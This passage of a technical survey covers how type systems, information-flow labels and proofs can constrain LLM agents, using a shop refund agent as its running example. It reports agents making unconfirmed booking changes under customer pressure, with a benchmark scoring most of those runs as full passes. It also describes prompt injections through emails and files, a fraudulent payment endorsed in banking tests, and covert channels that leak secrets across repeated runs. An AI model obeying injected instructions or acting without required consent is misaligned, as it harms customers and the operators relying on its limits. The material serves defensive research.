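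Garby and colleagues demonstrate the problem with an agent whose user asks it to send a meeting reminder. The agent reads an email containing an injected instruction to send a cancellation instead, and it does. The outgoing message is marked U in that run, but also in a run with a harmless email. The mark means only that an outsider could have influenced the message. A rule that outgoing text must be trusted would block both messages. Under that rule, an agent with a single conversation could no longer take sensitive actions once it had read an email.

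Odersky and colleagues argue that run-time tracking has a gap here, because values lose their labels when they enter the conversation as natural language. That is true if the tracker labels only a program's variables. Garby and colleagues close the gap by giving the conversation its own label, which rises with every message sent to the model and passes to every response.

### Separating the planner from the reader

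An agent can use separate contexts for instructions and untrusted text if one context can't safely hold both. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed doing this with two models, in what he called the dual-LLM pattern. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted data. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the data, and the privileged model handles its answers only as named variables, without seeing their contents.

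For the refund agent, the privileged model might write a program that uses the quarantined model to extract the order number from an email, looks up the order, uses the quarantined model again to check whether the customer reports a missing parcel, and pays the refund if so. An injected instruction to refund every order can't add a step to this program. It can still corrupt the quarantined model's output, for example by supplying another customer's order number, so the program also needs the ownership check.

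CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds labels to the pattern. Its privileged model writes programs in a restricted form of Python, and a custom interpreter runs them, labels each value and checks a policy before sensitive tool calls. The labels matter because separation alone can fail. Garby and colleagues turned off CaMeL's policy checks and told it to read a file and follow the instructions in it precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for each tool and used the file's contents to select the branch, so the file controlled which tool ran, which the pattern is meant to prevent.

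CaMeL's interpreter also has faults. Garby and colleagues found that it updates labels only on the branch a program takes, so it misses the implicit flow described above. They also found that inserting an untrusted value into a string makes the result trusted. CaMeL has no soundness theorem, and trying to prove one would have exposed such mistakes.

FIDES, by Costa and colleagues (2025), also combines the two-model design with labels, and it does have a noninterference theorem, which holds for any set of tools but for only one agent loop. FIDES deliberately ignores secrets that affect which branch a program takes, so its confidentiality guarantee covers only explicit flows. Both systems build the separation into their architecture, while the next three let a programmer express it in code.

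### TACIT: secrets in a wrapper

TACIT returns the contents of confidential files inside a wrapper type, `Classified`. The wrapper has a method called `map`, which applies a function to the contents and wraps the result again. The function must be pure, and the compiler enforces this with the capture sets it already uses to track permissions. If the shop supplied fraud notes in the same form, the compiler would treat these two lines differently:

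```scala
val note: Classified[String] = fraudNote(orderId)

note.map(n => n.contains("chargeback"))    // accepted
note.map(n => { mailer.reply(n); n })      // rejected
```

The function on the last line uses the `mailer` capability, so its type is `String ->{mailer} String`, and `map` accepts only `String -> String`. The program can't get around this by opening a new file or network connection inside the function, because that requires a capability too. Another method, `reveal`, unwraps the contents, but it requires an access capability that the agent doesn't have.

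The wrapper also deals with implicit flows. The accepted line produces a `Classified[Boolean]`, but Scala's `if` requires a plain `Boolean`. A program can therefore branch on the secret only inside `map`, where neither branch can change or send anything. Exceptions could also leak information, since a function could fail for some secrets but not others. Odersky and colleagues have agent functions return exceptions as ordinary failure values, which the wrapper can then hold too.

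TACIT's design assumes that an attacker may fully control the cloud model behind the agent, so secrets must never enter the model's context. TACIT therefore has two output channels. When a program prints a classified value, the channel that feeds the model's context receives only `Classified(****)`, and a second channel displays the real contents on the user's terminal. Unclassified text appears on both. In the refund agent, the terminal would have to belong to a staff member, because a customer using it would see the fraud notes.

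The agent can still work with text it can't see. A function called `chat` sends classified text to a separate, trusted model, which might run on the shop's own machines, and wraps the answer. In a two-turn example from Odersky and colleagues, the agent first reads a confidential contract, has the trusted model summarise it and prints the summary, which the user can read but the agent can't. The permission to read files expires at the end of that block, but the wrapped summary remains. In the next turn, the agent computes the summary's length, which is also classified.

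`Classified` protects confidentiality much better than integrity. If emails reach the cloud model as ordinary text, they can steer it towards anything its permissions allow. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that TACIT doesn't prevent this and only blocks actions outside those permissions. `Classified` also relies on Scala's safe mode to guarantee purity. Proving that it does is still future work, although machine-checked soundness proofs exist for the basic type system behind capture checking.

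### LIO: a label that rises as the program reads

ELBA takes its information-flow control from LIO, a Haskell library that Deian Stefan, Alejandro Russo and others published in 2011. An LIO computation has a current label, which summarises everything the computation has read. Reading data raises the label, and before each write LIO checks the label against what the destination permits. ELBA's labels record who may see the data and which sources influenced it.

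Zhou and colleagues give such computations the type `DC`. With versions of the shop's functions written for LIO, the refund agent might include:

```haskell
handleEmail :: EmailId -> OwnOrder -> DC Receipt
handleEmail e order = do
  text <- readEmail e        -- label now includes the sender
  refundOwn order 4000       -- stops with an error
```

This program is well typed, so it compiles and starts. The error occurs at run time, when `refundOwn` detects that the sender has influenced the computation. The type `DC` ensures that model-written code can reach the tools only through operations that check the label, but the label exists only at run time.

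In the example, the amount is a constant and the program never uses `text`, yet LIO still refuses the payment because it keeps one label for the whole computation and doesn't track individual variables. This is strict, but it also prevents the implicit flow that CaMeL missed. A program has to read a secret before it can branch on it, and reading it raises the label for both branches.

With a single label, reading one email would block every later refund. LIO's function `toLabeled` avoids this by running part of a program separately. The label can rise inside that part, and the result comes back as a sealed value that leaves the outer label unchanged. If that part is a call to a sub-agent, the program has the structure of the dual-LLM pattern. The outer agent can pass the sealed result to a tool that checks the result's label, but it can't read the result without raising its own label.

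Unlike a quarantined model, the sub-agent may use tools, but the check on each tool limits what it can do after reading untrusted data. Zhou and colleagues call their rule a "low watermark" policy. When a model reads data from an untrusted source, its privileges fall to those of the source. A sub-agent that has read a customer's email could then do only what the shop would let that customer do directly.

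ELBA's soundness theorem covers less here than for permissions, because its proof leaves out the model's randomness. The theorem therefore cannot rule out leaks in which a secret changes how often each reply occurs but not which replies are possible, as in the example of the 70% and 40% approval rates.

### LLMbda: scaffolding with a proof

LLMbda is an untyped agent language that tracks labels at run time. Garby and colleagues verified its interpreter in Lean. The interpreter acts as the agent's scaffolding, sending prompts to the model and running the code it returns, so the proofs also cover programs that the model writes during a run.

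A running program always has a current conversation with the model. The operator `@` sends a prompt and returns the response. `clear` empties the conversation. `fork` runs an expression on a copy of the conversation and then restores the original. With these, the quarantined model of the dual-LLM pattern becomes a short function, shown here in simplified form:

```
let quarantine = \prompt. fork (let _ = clear in @prompt)
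```

Suppose the refund agent passes an email to `quarantine`. The email enters only the temporary conversation, whose label rises to {U}, and the answer carries the same label. The main conversation stays at { }, so the agent can continue to plan in it. Garby and colleagues repeated the meeting example using `quarantine` and a planner that wrote its program before it read any email. The injected text failed to steer the agent, which sent the reminder. When the email tool checked the reminder, the subject and body were trusted, but the recipient's address was untrusted because the quarantined model had taken it from the email, and an attacker might have been able to change it.

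The interpreter also tracks the labels on the conditions that led the program to its current point. In one of the paper's examples, a program asks the model to remember that *x* is false, sends it a correction only if a secret is true, and then asks for the value of *x*. This is another implicit flow, but through the conversation instead of a variable. When the secret is true, the interpreter stops the program before it sends the correction, because a secret must not affect a public conversation.

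The central theorem states that every LLMbda program satisfies termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. "Termination-insensitive" means that a secret may affect whether a run finishes, but nothing else that the observer can see. Stating this precisely is harder than it sounds, and Garby and colleagues report that their first attempt, which compared the outputs of only those runs that finish, turned out to be wrong. Suppose the public outcomes have these probabilities:

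| Public outcome | Note reads "none" | Note reads "suspected" |
|---|---|---|
| Refund approved | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Refund declined | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| No result | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The definition requires the two columns to be compatible, which means that some single distribution gives each finished outcome at least as much probability as either column does. The columns are compatible if the larger figures from each of the first two rows add up to at most 1. Here the sum is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, so they are compatible, and the runs without a result could account for the whole difference between them. If every run finished, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 in one column and 0.5 in both rows of the other, the sum would be 1.3 and the definition would be violated. For programs that always finish, compatible distributions must be equal, which is the strict definition of probabilistic noninterference.

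The proof constructs the common distribution by defining a second interpreter, which skips a computation as soon as its label exceeds what the observer may see and puts a dummy value in its place. Garby and colleagues prove that this interpreter yields each visible outcome at least as often as the real one, that its results are the same for any two inputs that look alike to the observer, and that its probabilities add up to at most 1. It therefore supplies the distribution that the definition requires. The argument makes no assumption about the code the model writes, so it holds even if an attacker dictates that code.

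A further theorem connects this mathematics to the program that runs. If the model's responses follow the assumed distribution, the interpreter's outcomes do too. CaMeL and TACIT have no such machine-checked theorem about the whole agent.

### Deliberate exceptions

An agent that strictly obeyed noninterference could not let an email affect any trusted action, so it could never pay a refund that a customer requested by email. Reclassification, a deliberate change to a value's label, permits such a flow. It is called declassification when it lowers a value's secrecy and endorsement when it treats an untrusted value as trusted. LLMbda provides endorsement through its `endorse` operation.

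How much influence an endorsement gives an attacker depends on how many different values it accepts. Suppose the quarantined model sorts complaints into "late", "damaged", "duplicate" and "other", and the program endorses the result only if it is one of these four. An attacker can then control only the choice of category, which is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. FIDES has an optional rule based on the same reasoning. Account numbers and free text can take many more values, and Garby and colleagues' banking agent has to endorse account numbers that it finds in files.

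One safeguard is that an endorsed value can't become more trusted than the code that endorsed it. If a program builds code from an email and runs it, an `endorse` in that code has no effect. The safeguard fails if the program has already endorsed the email as trusted, so Garby and colleagues also offer a variant that marks each endorsed value and refuses to endorse it again. They have not proved exactly what this variant guarantees.

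Their second main theorem, insulated noninterference, limits the damage from a bad endorsement. Each label has an integrity part and a confidentiality part, and the theorem applies to an observer who ignores integrity. For that observer, the original guarantee holds no matter what an attacker puts into the untrusted inputs or what the program endorses. A careless endorsement in the refund agent might let an email set the amount of a payment, but it could not reveal the fraud note. With the two parts swapped, the theorem also shows that declassifying a secret doesn't make untrusted data trusted.

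The theorem doesn't help decide which endorsements are wise. In one of the banking tests, the agent had to read a file and follow its payment instructions, but an attacker had replaced the contents with a fraudulent request. The agent endorsed the contents, and in some runs it made the payment. Removing `endorse` from the language blocked the attack, but the agent could then no longer pay a genuine bill from a file.

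Santos-Grueiro narrows such exceptions with typed releases, which each allow a validated value to reach one particular field of an action. For instance, a file path found in an error log may fill the path field of a tool call, but can't select the tool or mark the call as approved. For refunds, an order number from an email could be released only to the order field. Text copied into a comment may remain there as evidence, but it counts as untrusted again when another agent reads it. Santos-Grueiro claims only that the host checks these conditions before each action, not that the model itself satisfies noninterference.

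### Timing, repeated runs and wrong labels

A covert channel is a route for information that the designers did not intend as an output, such as the time a program takes to run. Odersky and colleagues note that a function inside `map` could take longer for some secrets than for others, and that an observer who measured the delay could learn a bit of information. Their types don't prevent this, and the theorems about LLMbda concern the results of a run, not how long it takes.

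Whether a run finishes is another covert channel. It reveals at most one bit per run, but repeated runs can reveal a whole secret. If the same secret is present in every run, and whether each run finishes depends on the answer to a different yes-or-no question about it, *k* runs can distinguish 2ᵏ possible secrets. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so 14 runs are enough, since 2¹⁴ is 16,384. A 16-digit number takes 54 runs.

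Garby and colleagues found this weakness in CaMeL. Its interpreter checks each attempt, but the Python loop that retries after a failure runs outside the interpreter and does not track what the failure revealed. In LLMbda the retry loop is part of the program, so the theorem covers all the attempts as one run. But a shop that starts a new run for each email still has many runs. Limiting how many runs can use the same secret would help, and so would reporting failures only to staff.

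The theorem also limits the difference between the two distributions of outputs, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. This difference is at most the average probability that a run fails to finish. If 5% of runs fail to finish whatever the secret is, changing the secret can shift the distribution for one run by at most 0.05. These shifts can add up over independent runs, so after 20 runs the limit reaches 1 and no longer guarantees anything.

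Agents that send messages while they work may reveal more, because an observer can see how far a run got before it stopped. With 15 messages, there are 16 possible stopping points, so where the run stopped can reveal up to 4 bits. LLMbda's model simplifies this by treating tools and data sources as part of the program, which Garby and colleagues list as a limitation.

These guarantees all depend on correct labels, too. Suppose the shop's developers mark everything from the order database as trusted, but each order includes delivery instructions that the customer typed at checkout. An injected command in that field would reach the agent with a trusted label, and the attack would succeed even though the theorems still held. Doshi and colleagues observe that labels often require expensive manual work or come from unreliable inference. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting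 agents to tools, offers only a few optional annotations. Doshi and colleagues propose making tools declare what they can do, whether their data is confidential and whether their output is trustworthy. A tool could also mark data as "unsure", and the agent would then have to ask a person before using it. For tools from an open market, somebody would still have to check that these declarations were true.

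## Can types enforce order, human approval and spending limits?

Suppose the shop requires a manager to approve every refund, allows each approval to be used only once, and limits the agent to $100 in refunds per run. A program can break all three rules by calling `refundOwn` fifty times on the sender's own orders, even though its permissions allow each call. Under these rules, whether a refund is allowed depends on what happened earlier in the run, so the types have to change as the program proceeds.

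### Stages of a refund

In 1986 Robert Strom and Shaula Yemini introduced typestate, in which an object's current state determines which operations a program may use on it. For example, a program may read a file only while the file is open. Haskell can express this with an indexed monad, a type of computation that names the state before it runs and the state after:

```haskell
data Stage = Checked | Approved | Declined | Closed

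andThen     :: Run i j a -> (a -> Run j k b) -> Run i k b
askManager  :: Cents -> Run Approved k b -> Run Declined k b -> Run Checked k b
payRefund   :: Cents -> Run Approved Closed ()
sendRefusal :: Run Declined Closed ()
```

A computation of type `Run i j a` moves the run from stage `i` to stage `j` and returns an `a`. `andThen` joins two computations only if the first ends at the stage where the second begins. Since the manager may say no, `askManager` takes two continuations, one for each answer, and the type checker examines both. It accepts `askManager 4000 (payRefund 4000) sendRefusal` and rejects the same program with the continuations swapped. But it also accepts `askManager 4000 (payRefund 40000) sendRefusal`, which requests approval for $40 and pays $400, because the stage records that the manager approved something but not what the manager approved.

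This method needs a program to check, so if the model makes ordinary tool calls instead, the scaffolding has to enforce the order turn by turn. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) presents a Python library that does this. The developer declares the state in which each tool is legal and the state it leads to. When Python loads the agent's definition, the library checks that every state can reach an outcome. During a run, it offers the model only the tools that are legal in the current state. *Strabo* (2026) describes an adapter that similarly lists the actions open to an agent at each point.

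Sikaroudi tested the library on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers. The airline's policy requires an explicit "yes" before any change to a booking. When the customers cooperated, an ordinary agent with the rule in its prompt always followed it. Sikaroudi then had the customers answer the first request for confirmation with something like "just do it and stop asking". When GPT-4.1 ran the ordinary agent, it then made unconfirmed changes in 13 of the 50 tasks. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the same thing happened in 29 out of 128 runs. The Concordat agent never did. Its design guarantees that result, because the same keyword test decides both whether the agent may change a booking and whether a change counts as a violation. The test can also mistake a partial refusal for consent, since it would accept "yes, but not that one".

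The benchmark missed most of these violations. In the first set of Haiku runs, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still received full marks because the final booking was correct. Enforcing the rule had no significant effect on task success. With Haiku, the Concordat agent passed 105 runs and the ordinary agent passed 112. In most cases where only the ordinary agent passed, the Concordat agent had transferred an impatient customer to a person.

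### An approval that works once

A token can record what the manager approved. If `askManager` returns an `Approval` that contains the order and the amount, `payRefund` needs no other argument and can't pay a different sum. As with `OwnOrder`, the library hides the constructor, so a program can get an approval only by asking. But an ordinary Haskell value can be used any number of times, and a program could pay the same approval twice. Linear types prevent this. A value with a linear type must be used exactly once, and Haskell marks a function that uses its argument this way with `%1`:

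```haskell
askManager :: OwnOrder -> Cents -> Shop (Maybe Approval)
payRefund  :: Approval %1 -> Shop ()
giveBack   :: Approval %1 -> Shop ()
```

A program doesn't compile if it passes one approval to `payRefund` twice, or if it receives an approval and never uses it. It must therefore call `giveBack` to return an approval it no longer needs. The operators that join `Shop` actions must be linear too, or a program could store a payment as an action and run it twice.

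A weaker rule, affine typing, allows a value to be used at most once. It also stops double payments, but an agent could promise a refund and then drop the approval. Linear types don't allow the approval to be dropped, so they can express duties as well as limits. Doshi and colleagues want their calendar agent to send each attendee one email after every change to an event. A function that changes an event could return a linear token for each attendee, which only the email function can consume. Doshi and colleagues have so far checked their rules only in a formal model, and plan to build the engine that enforces them.

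### A budget of 100

Graded types attach a quantity to a computation's type. Here the quantity is the number of dollars it refunds:

```haskell
refund :: OrderId -> SNat n -> Spend n ()
both   :: Spend m a -> Spend n b -> Spend (m + n) b
within :: (n <= 100) => Spend n a -> Shop a
```

`SNat n` is a type whose only value is the number `n`. Refunds of 60 and 30 have the combined type `Spend 90 ()`, which `within` accepts. Adding a refund of 20 gives `Spend 110 ()`, and the program doesn't compile because 110 is more than the limit of 100.

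This works only if the amounts are in the program's text, but the refund agent reads them from a database. The comparison then has to happen at run time, and the types can ensure that no payment skips it. The shop's library could replace the earlier `payRefund` with these functions:

```haskell
data Outcome = Fits Budget Funded | TooBig Budget Approval

reserve   :: Budget %1 -> Approval %1 -> Outcome
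payRefund :: Funded %1 -> Shop ()
```

`reserve` compares the approved amount with what is left. If the amount fits, `reserve` returns a smaller budget and a `Funded` token, which is the approval with its money set aside. The token is evidence that the comparison succeeded, and `payRefund` accepts nothing else. If the amount is too big, the program gets back the unchanged budget and the unused approval. One step of the agent then looks like this:

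```haskell
settle :: Budget %1 -> Approval %1 -> Shop Budget
settle budget approval = case reserve budget approval of
  Fits   rest funded -> payRefund funded `thenReturn` rest
  TooBig rest unused -> giveBack unused `thenReturn` rest
```

`thenReturn` carries out an action and passes on the remaining budget. Three approved requests go as follows:

| Refund | Budget before | Comparison | Result | Budget after |
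|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 60 ≤ 100 | Paid | 40 |
| 30 | 40 | 30 ≤ 40 | Paid | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 > 10 | Refused | 10 |

The budget has to be linear as well. Otherwise a program could check all three requests against the original budget of 100. Each amount is below 100, so every check would pass and the agent would pay out 110.

In Haskell, `Funded` is good evidence only if the programmer wrote `reserve` correctly. Lean can demand a proof of the inequality itself:

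```lean
def pay (left amount : Nat) (ok : amount ≤ left) : Nat :=
  left - amount

def tryPay (left amount : Nat) : Option Nat :=
  if ok : amount ≤ left then some (pay left amount ok) else none
```

`pay` stands for the payment and returns the new balance. When the comparison succeeds, Lean names the resulting proof `ok` and makes it available after `then`. Without the comparison, the program has no third argument for `pay` and doesn't compile. But Lean has no linear types, so a program can still call `tryPay 100 20` after it has spent 90. Idris 2, a research language, supports both linear and dependent types.

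### Budgets in working systems

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) applies a budget of this kind to the money that agents spend on model calls. It collects 63 confirmed reports of agents overspending, such as retry loops that ran up bills before anyone noticed, and presents a library in Rust, where ordinary values are affine. Spending from a budget consumes it and returns a new budget for the remainder, along with a receipt. Splitting a budget gives two smaller ones. The compiler rejects a program that copies a budget or uses one it has already handed to a sub-agent, but the library enforces the spending limit itself at run time, by subtraction.

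In one experiment, three sub-agents ran at once under a budget of 60 units, and each model call used 23. In a Python version without a lock, all three checked the budget before any of them recorded its spending, so they spent 69 units in all 30 trials. A Python version with a lock never exceeded the budget, and neither did the Rust library. The library's type therefore gave no tighter limit than a correct counter, but the faulty version didn't compile when Khan translated it into Rust.

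Splitting the budget stopped all the sub-agents from running, because each received 20 units and the library needed to reserve 31 for a call. The locked counter let one run. The library reserves more than a call is likely to cost because the price depends on the length of the answer. Even the reserve may be too small when hidden reasoning is billed. A refund is easier to limit because the shop knows the amount before it pays.

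Sikaroudi also splits budgets between agents, but only with run-time checks. An early version of Concordat accepted negative amounts, so splitting a budget could increase the original agent's allowance. Lean's `Nat` has no negative numbers, but if `Cents` allowed them, the refund agent would have the same fault, because −50 would pass the comparison and subtracting it would add 50 to the budget.

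Much of this is still a proposal for agents that write typed programs. Zhou and colleagues list linear types, graded types and refinement types (ordinary types narrowed by a condition, such as amounts between 0 and 100) as possible extensions of ELBA that could provide bounded resources and one-shot authorizations. They have not built these extensions. λ-Tool, a small typed language that a model writes in place of Python, already uses linear types. Its documentation, *lambda tool*, lists double writes and accidental re-execution among the errors they prevent. The language also requires programs to handle every possible error and replaces recursion with bounded loops, so every program finishes.

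### Protocols between two or more parties

Approval involves a conversation, and both sides have to follow it. Session types, which Kohei Honda introduced in 1993, describe the messages on a channel in order. In simplified notation, with `!` for send and `?` for receive:

```
agent   = !Request . ( ?Approval . End  &  ?Reason . End )
manager = ?Request . ( !Approval . End  ⊕  !Reason . End )
```

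The agent sends a request and must handle either an approval or a reason for refusal, whichever the manager's side chooses to send. The two sides have the same type, except that sending and receiving are swapped, and the checker verifies each program against its own side's type. The channel's type changes after every message, so session types rely on linear types to stop a program from reusing the channel at its old type.

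Multiparty session types extend this to larger groups. The developer writes one global protocol, and a procedure called projection derives each participant's part. According to *What is a Good Projection?* (2026), the method aims to guarantee that no message has an unexpected form, that the participants never all wait for one another, and that every message eventually arrives. These guarantees depend on the projection procedure, so each new procedure has needed its own proof.

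*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) applies a related method to agents in a Python system called ZipperGen. It treats model calls, tool calls and human decisions as opaque typed functions, and proves in Lean that the programs derived from a workflow by projection can't deadlock. If only one participant knows which branch the workflow has taken, ZipperGen adds messages that tell the others. A model can also write the global workflow during a run, and the model doesn't have to match every send with a receive in every branch because projection does that.

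Projection keeps a tool call after a human approval if the workflow puts it there, but a workflow can easily leave that order out. In an example from Bollig and colleagues, a planner sends its plan to a human reviewer and then to an executor. The reviewer's comments go to a coordinator that writes the final summary, so the executor may carry out the plan before the reviewer has read it. Bollig and colleagues intend this, but in a refund workflow the same structure could let the executor pay the customer while the manager was still deciding, and the proof that the workflow cannot deadlock would still hold.

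### Approvals that nobody read

An `Approval` proves only that `askManager` returned one. In Concordat, the application supplies the approval function, so a function that always approves satisfies the protocol. A person can also approve almost every request. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

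Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. That check is itself a learned component, so a token it issued would prove even less about human consent. People also seem to read some requests more carefully than others, since users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them. A manager who sees a few large refunds a day, each with the customer's email and the order, will probably read them more carefully than one who has to confirm every $5 credit.

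### One call, two payments

Linear types count uses in the program, but a payment service across the network moves the customer's money. If a refund request times out, the program can't tell whether the request was lost or only the reply. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking before a retry doesn't always help. Suppose that in one case the request was lost, and in another it is delayed and will still go through. Until the delayed refund becomes visible, every query gives the same answer in both cases. An agent that always completes a lost refund within ten minutes must resend the request within that time. If the delay is long enough, the agent will also resend the delayed request, and the customer will receive two refunds. Waiting longer works only if the service guarantees a maximum delay.

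In Li's simulations, frontier models duplicated 0.5% of writes when only the reply was lost and a query could show that the write had succeeded. They duplicated 56% when the request was still in transit, and 74% when the network delivered it twice. A program's types can't rule out this last kind of duplicate, because the network can deliver a single call twice.

The remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier attached to a request so that the service carries it out at most once. When every service in the simulation accepted keys, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. All the remaining ones came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it on a retry. Types can rule out both mistakes:

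```haskell
data Result = Paid Receipt | Unknown Pending

payRefund :: Funded %1 -> Shop Result
retry     :: Pending %1 -> Shop Result
```

The library creates the key along with the approval and keeps it inside the `Pending` token. After a timeout, the program can retry only with the same key, and it can't discard the token while the payment is unresolved. The payment service still has to treat requests with the same key as a single payment, which no type in the shop's code can guarantee.

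Tokens and budgets in a program also disappear when it ends. If the agent crashes after paying and starts again, it may present the manager's old decision and receive a new, unused token. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports 10,152 trials in which agents received uncertain results, such as timeouts and lost replies. The agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of the trials. A system that recorded only which tokens had been used issued a new one every time. The paper's own system, CapLease, keeps a permanent record of each confirmation, the action it covers and the number of uses left. It prevented every repeat in the tests when the service also honoured keys. A plain server database with the same records did equally well.

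The $100 budget has the same weakness. A shop that starts a new run for each email also starts a new budget, so ten emails could lead to $1,000 in refunds. A daily limit has to be stored in a database that all the runs share.

### Well-formed messages that are false

A session type guarantees that the manager's side replies with an approval or a reason, but the reason may be wrong. If a second model acts as the manager, it may approve a fraudulent claim in a message of the right type. Bollig and colleagues therefore exclude the correctness of model outputs and tool results from their guarantee.

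Rules about order also depend on what the system has recorded. If a warehouse worker scans the wrong parcel as returned, the run enters the stage where a refund is allowed. If the worker fails to scan a returned parcel, the customer can't get the refund they are owed. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) compared ways of using such records in simulated projects. Enforcing the recorded state helped when mistakes were frequent and the record was enough to identify them. It could do harm when the right action depended on a judgement the record couldn't settle, such as whether a damaged parcel deserves a full refund.

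## What can a proof assistant prove about an agent's workflow before it runs?

Most of the refund agent's code never calls the model. One function parses the model's reply into a `Decision`, another retries if parsing fails, and a third checks a refund against the shop's policy. A proof assistant can verify these functions like any other program. The whole workflow, from email to payment, is harder to verify because it includes model calls, and any proof about it needs assumptions about those calls.

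### The scaffolding as ordinary software

A retry loop written in Lean might look like this:

```lean
def retry (ask : Nat → Option Decision) : Nat → Option Decision
  | 0     => none
  | n + 1 => match ask n with
    | some d => some d
    | none   => retry ask n
```

Here `ask` stands for sending the prompt and parsing the reply, and it returns `none` if the reply doesn't parse. Lean accepts the definition because the number of remaining attempts falls each time, so the loop always stops. A programmer can also prove by induction that if every decision `ask` returns is within the refund limit, so is every decision `retry` returns. With no attempts left, the loop returns no decision. With *n* + 1 left, it either returns a decision straight from `ask` or continues with *n* attempts, which the proof has already covered. Since `ask` can be any function, the theorem holds whatever the model replies.

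Until recently, such proofs took too much work for most software. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which has about 8,700 lines of C. Experts took years to produce a machine-checked proof that the code does exactly what its specification requires.

Language models have made proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) puts the proofs at 180 million lines, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts them at a billion. The kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checks those lines so that people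 don't have to, but people still have to read the statement that the lines prove.

The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed random data to a library and check for crashes. Claude turned the expected outcome of each test into a theorem about every input under 64 MB. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorems cover 239 of these programs. They establish only that each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The proofs model the program as a single-threaded binary on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified Linux. Claude patched the bugs it found, so some of the proofs apply to repaired code. It also failed to prove some targets, whose specifications Anthropic published.

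If the refund agent used one of these libraries to decode attachments, the theorem would rule out a crash under those conditions. The library could still misread an amount of 40.00 as 4,000. There can also be faults in software whose correctness is assumed in the proof. For example, the blog kirancodes.me reported a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, which a verified version of the compression library zlib relies on.

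Developers have begun applying the same methods to agent scaffolding. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, had a model formalize the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, mostly in Lean. Given a couple of short prompts, the model proposed 16 fixes for bugs and race conditions (errors that depend on the timing of simultaneous events).

Finding bugs this way is easier than showing that none remain, because a model translated the code into Lean, as in Xu and colleagues' backend proofs, and the translation may be wrong. When researchers asked Claude for a formal description of Etcd, a widely used data store, it essentially reproduced the published algorithm on which Etcd is based. The description passed every check but bore little resemblance to Etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about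 46% on agreement with the code.

Anthropic's library proofs avoid this problem because they are about the compiled program. Garby and colleagues avoid it for LLMbda by verifying the interpreter. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, recommend using a mechanical translator, ideally one that has been proved correct. It takes less work to run the Lean version and the original on the same generated inputs and compare the results. This catches some translation mistakes but doesn't prove that the two versions agree on every input.

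### A contract for each step

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends verification to workflows that include model calls. Its Lean library represents a workflow as a graph. Each node is a step with an instruction and typed lists of the variables it reads and writes. Edges show which steps can follow each step, and they can form branches and loops.

Some checks need only the workflow's graph. Every step must be reachable, and every variable a step reads must be an input to the workflow or the output of an earlier step. One faulty workflow had four parallel searches and a later step to merge their results, but it lacked the step that collects results from parallel branches, so the merging step had nothing to read.

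The next layer adds a contract to each step, in the style that the computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced for ordinary programs in 1969. A precondition states what must hold before the step, and a postcondition states what should hold after it. For the refund agent:

| Step | Carried out by | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract | Model | The email has text | There is an order number |
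| Look up | Code | There is an order number | The order belongs to the sender |
| Judge | Model | The order belongs to the sender | The refund is within the order total and the policy allows it |
| Pay | Code | All of the conditions under "Look up" and "Judge" | The customer has the money |

The verifier starts with the conditions known to hold for the workflow's inputs. At each step, it checks that the conditions established so far imply its precondition, then adds its postcondition to them. If a developer changed the judging step to return only a category of complaint, nothing would establish that the refund is within the order total, so verification would fail at the payment step, before the agent had read any email. For a loop, the developer also supplies an invariant, a condition that holds before and after every pass.

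This catches mistakes that are easy to overlook in a long file of instructions. In one of Wang and colleagues' workflows, a step that searched a scientific paper for evidence produced a list called `snippets`, but the step that wrote the answer expected `passages` and a `summary`, which no step had produced. Another workflow, for fixing software, had the model check its fix but ran every step in a fresh conversation, so the model's context no longer contained details of the fix that the checking step needed.

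A language model writes the contracts from the steps' English instructions. Wang and colleagues reviewed 1,460 of the resulting conditions by hand and found 36 errors, most of which made a condition too permissive. Correcting them didn't change whether any workflow passed. But consistent contracts can still omit something important. If no contract covers who owns the order, a workflow that refunds someone other than the owner will pass.

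### The LLMExec assumption

A contract for ordinary code can be proved from the code. For a model call, Wang and colleagues assume it instead, and they call the assumption LLMExec. Write Π for the conditions that hold before a step *s*, and Π′ for those that hold after the model has carried it out:

∀*s* ∀Π: Π ⊨ pre(*s*) ⇒ ∃Π′: Π′ = LLM(*s*, Π) and Π′ ⊨ post(*s*)

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". In words, if a step's precondition holds, the model can produce a result that satisfies the step's postcondition. To justify this, Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that models usually do well on short tasks.

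"Can produce" is weaker than a payment system needs, since a model that usually gets a refund wrong can still get it right. The Lean version is weaker still. With shorter names, it reads:

```lean
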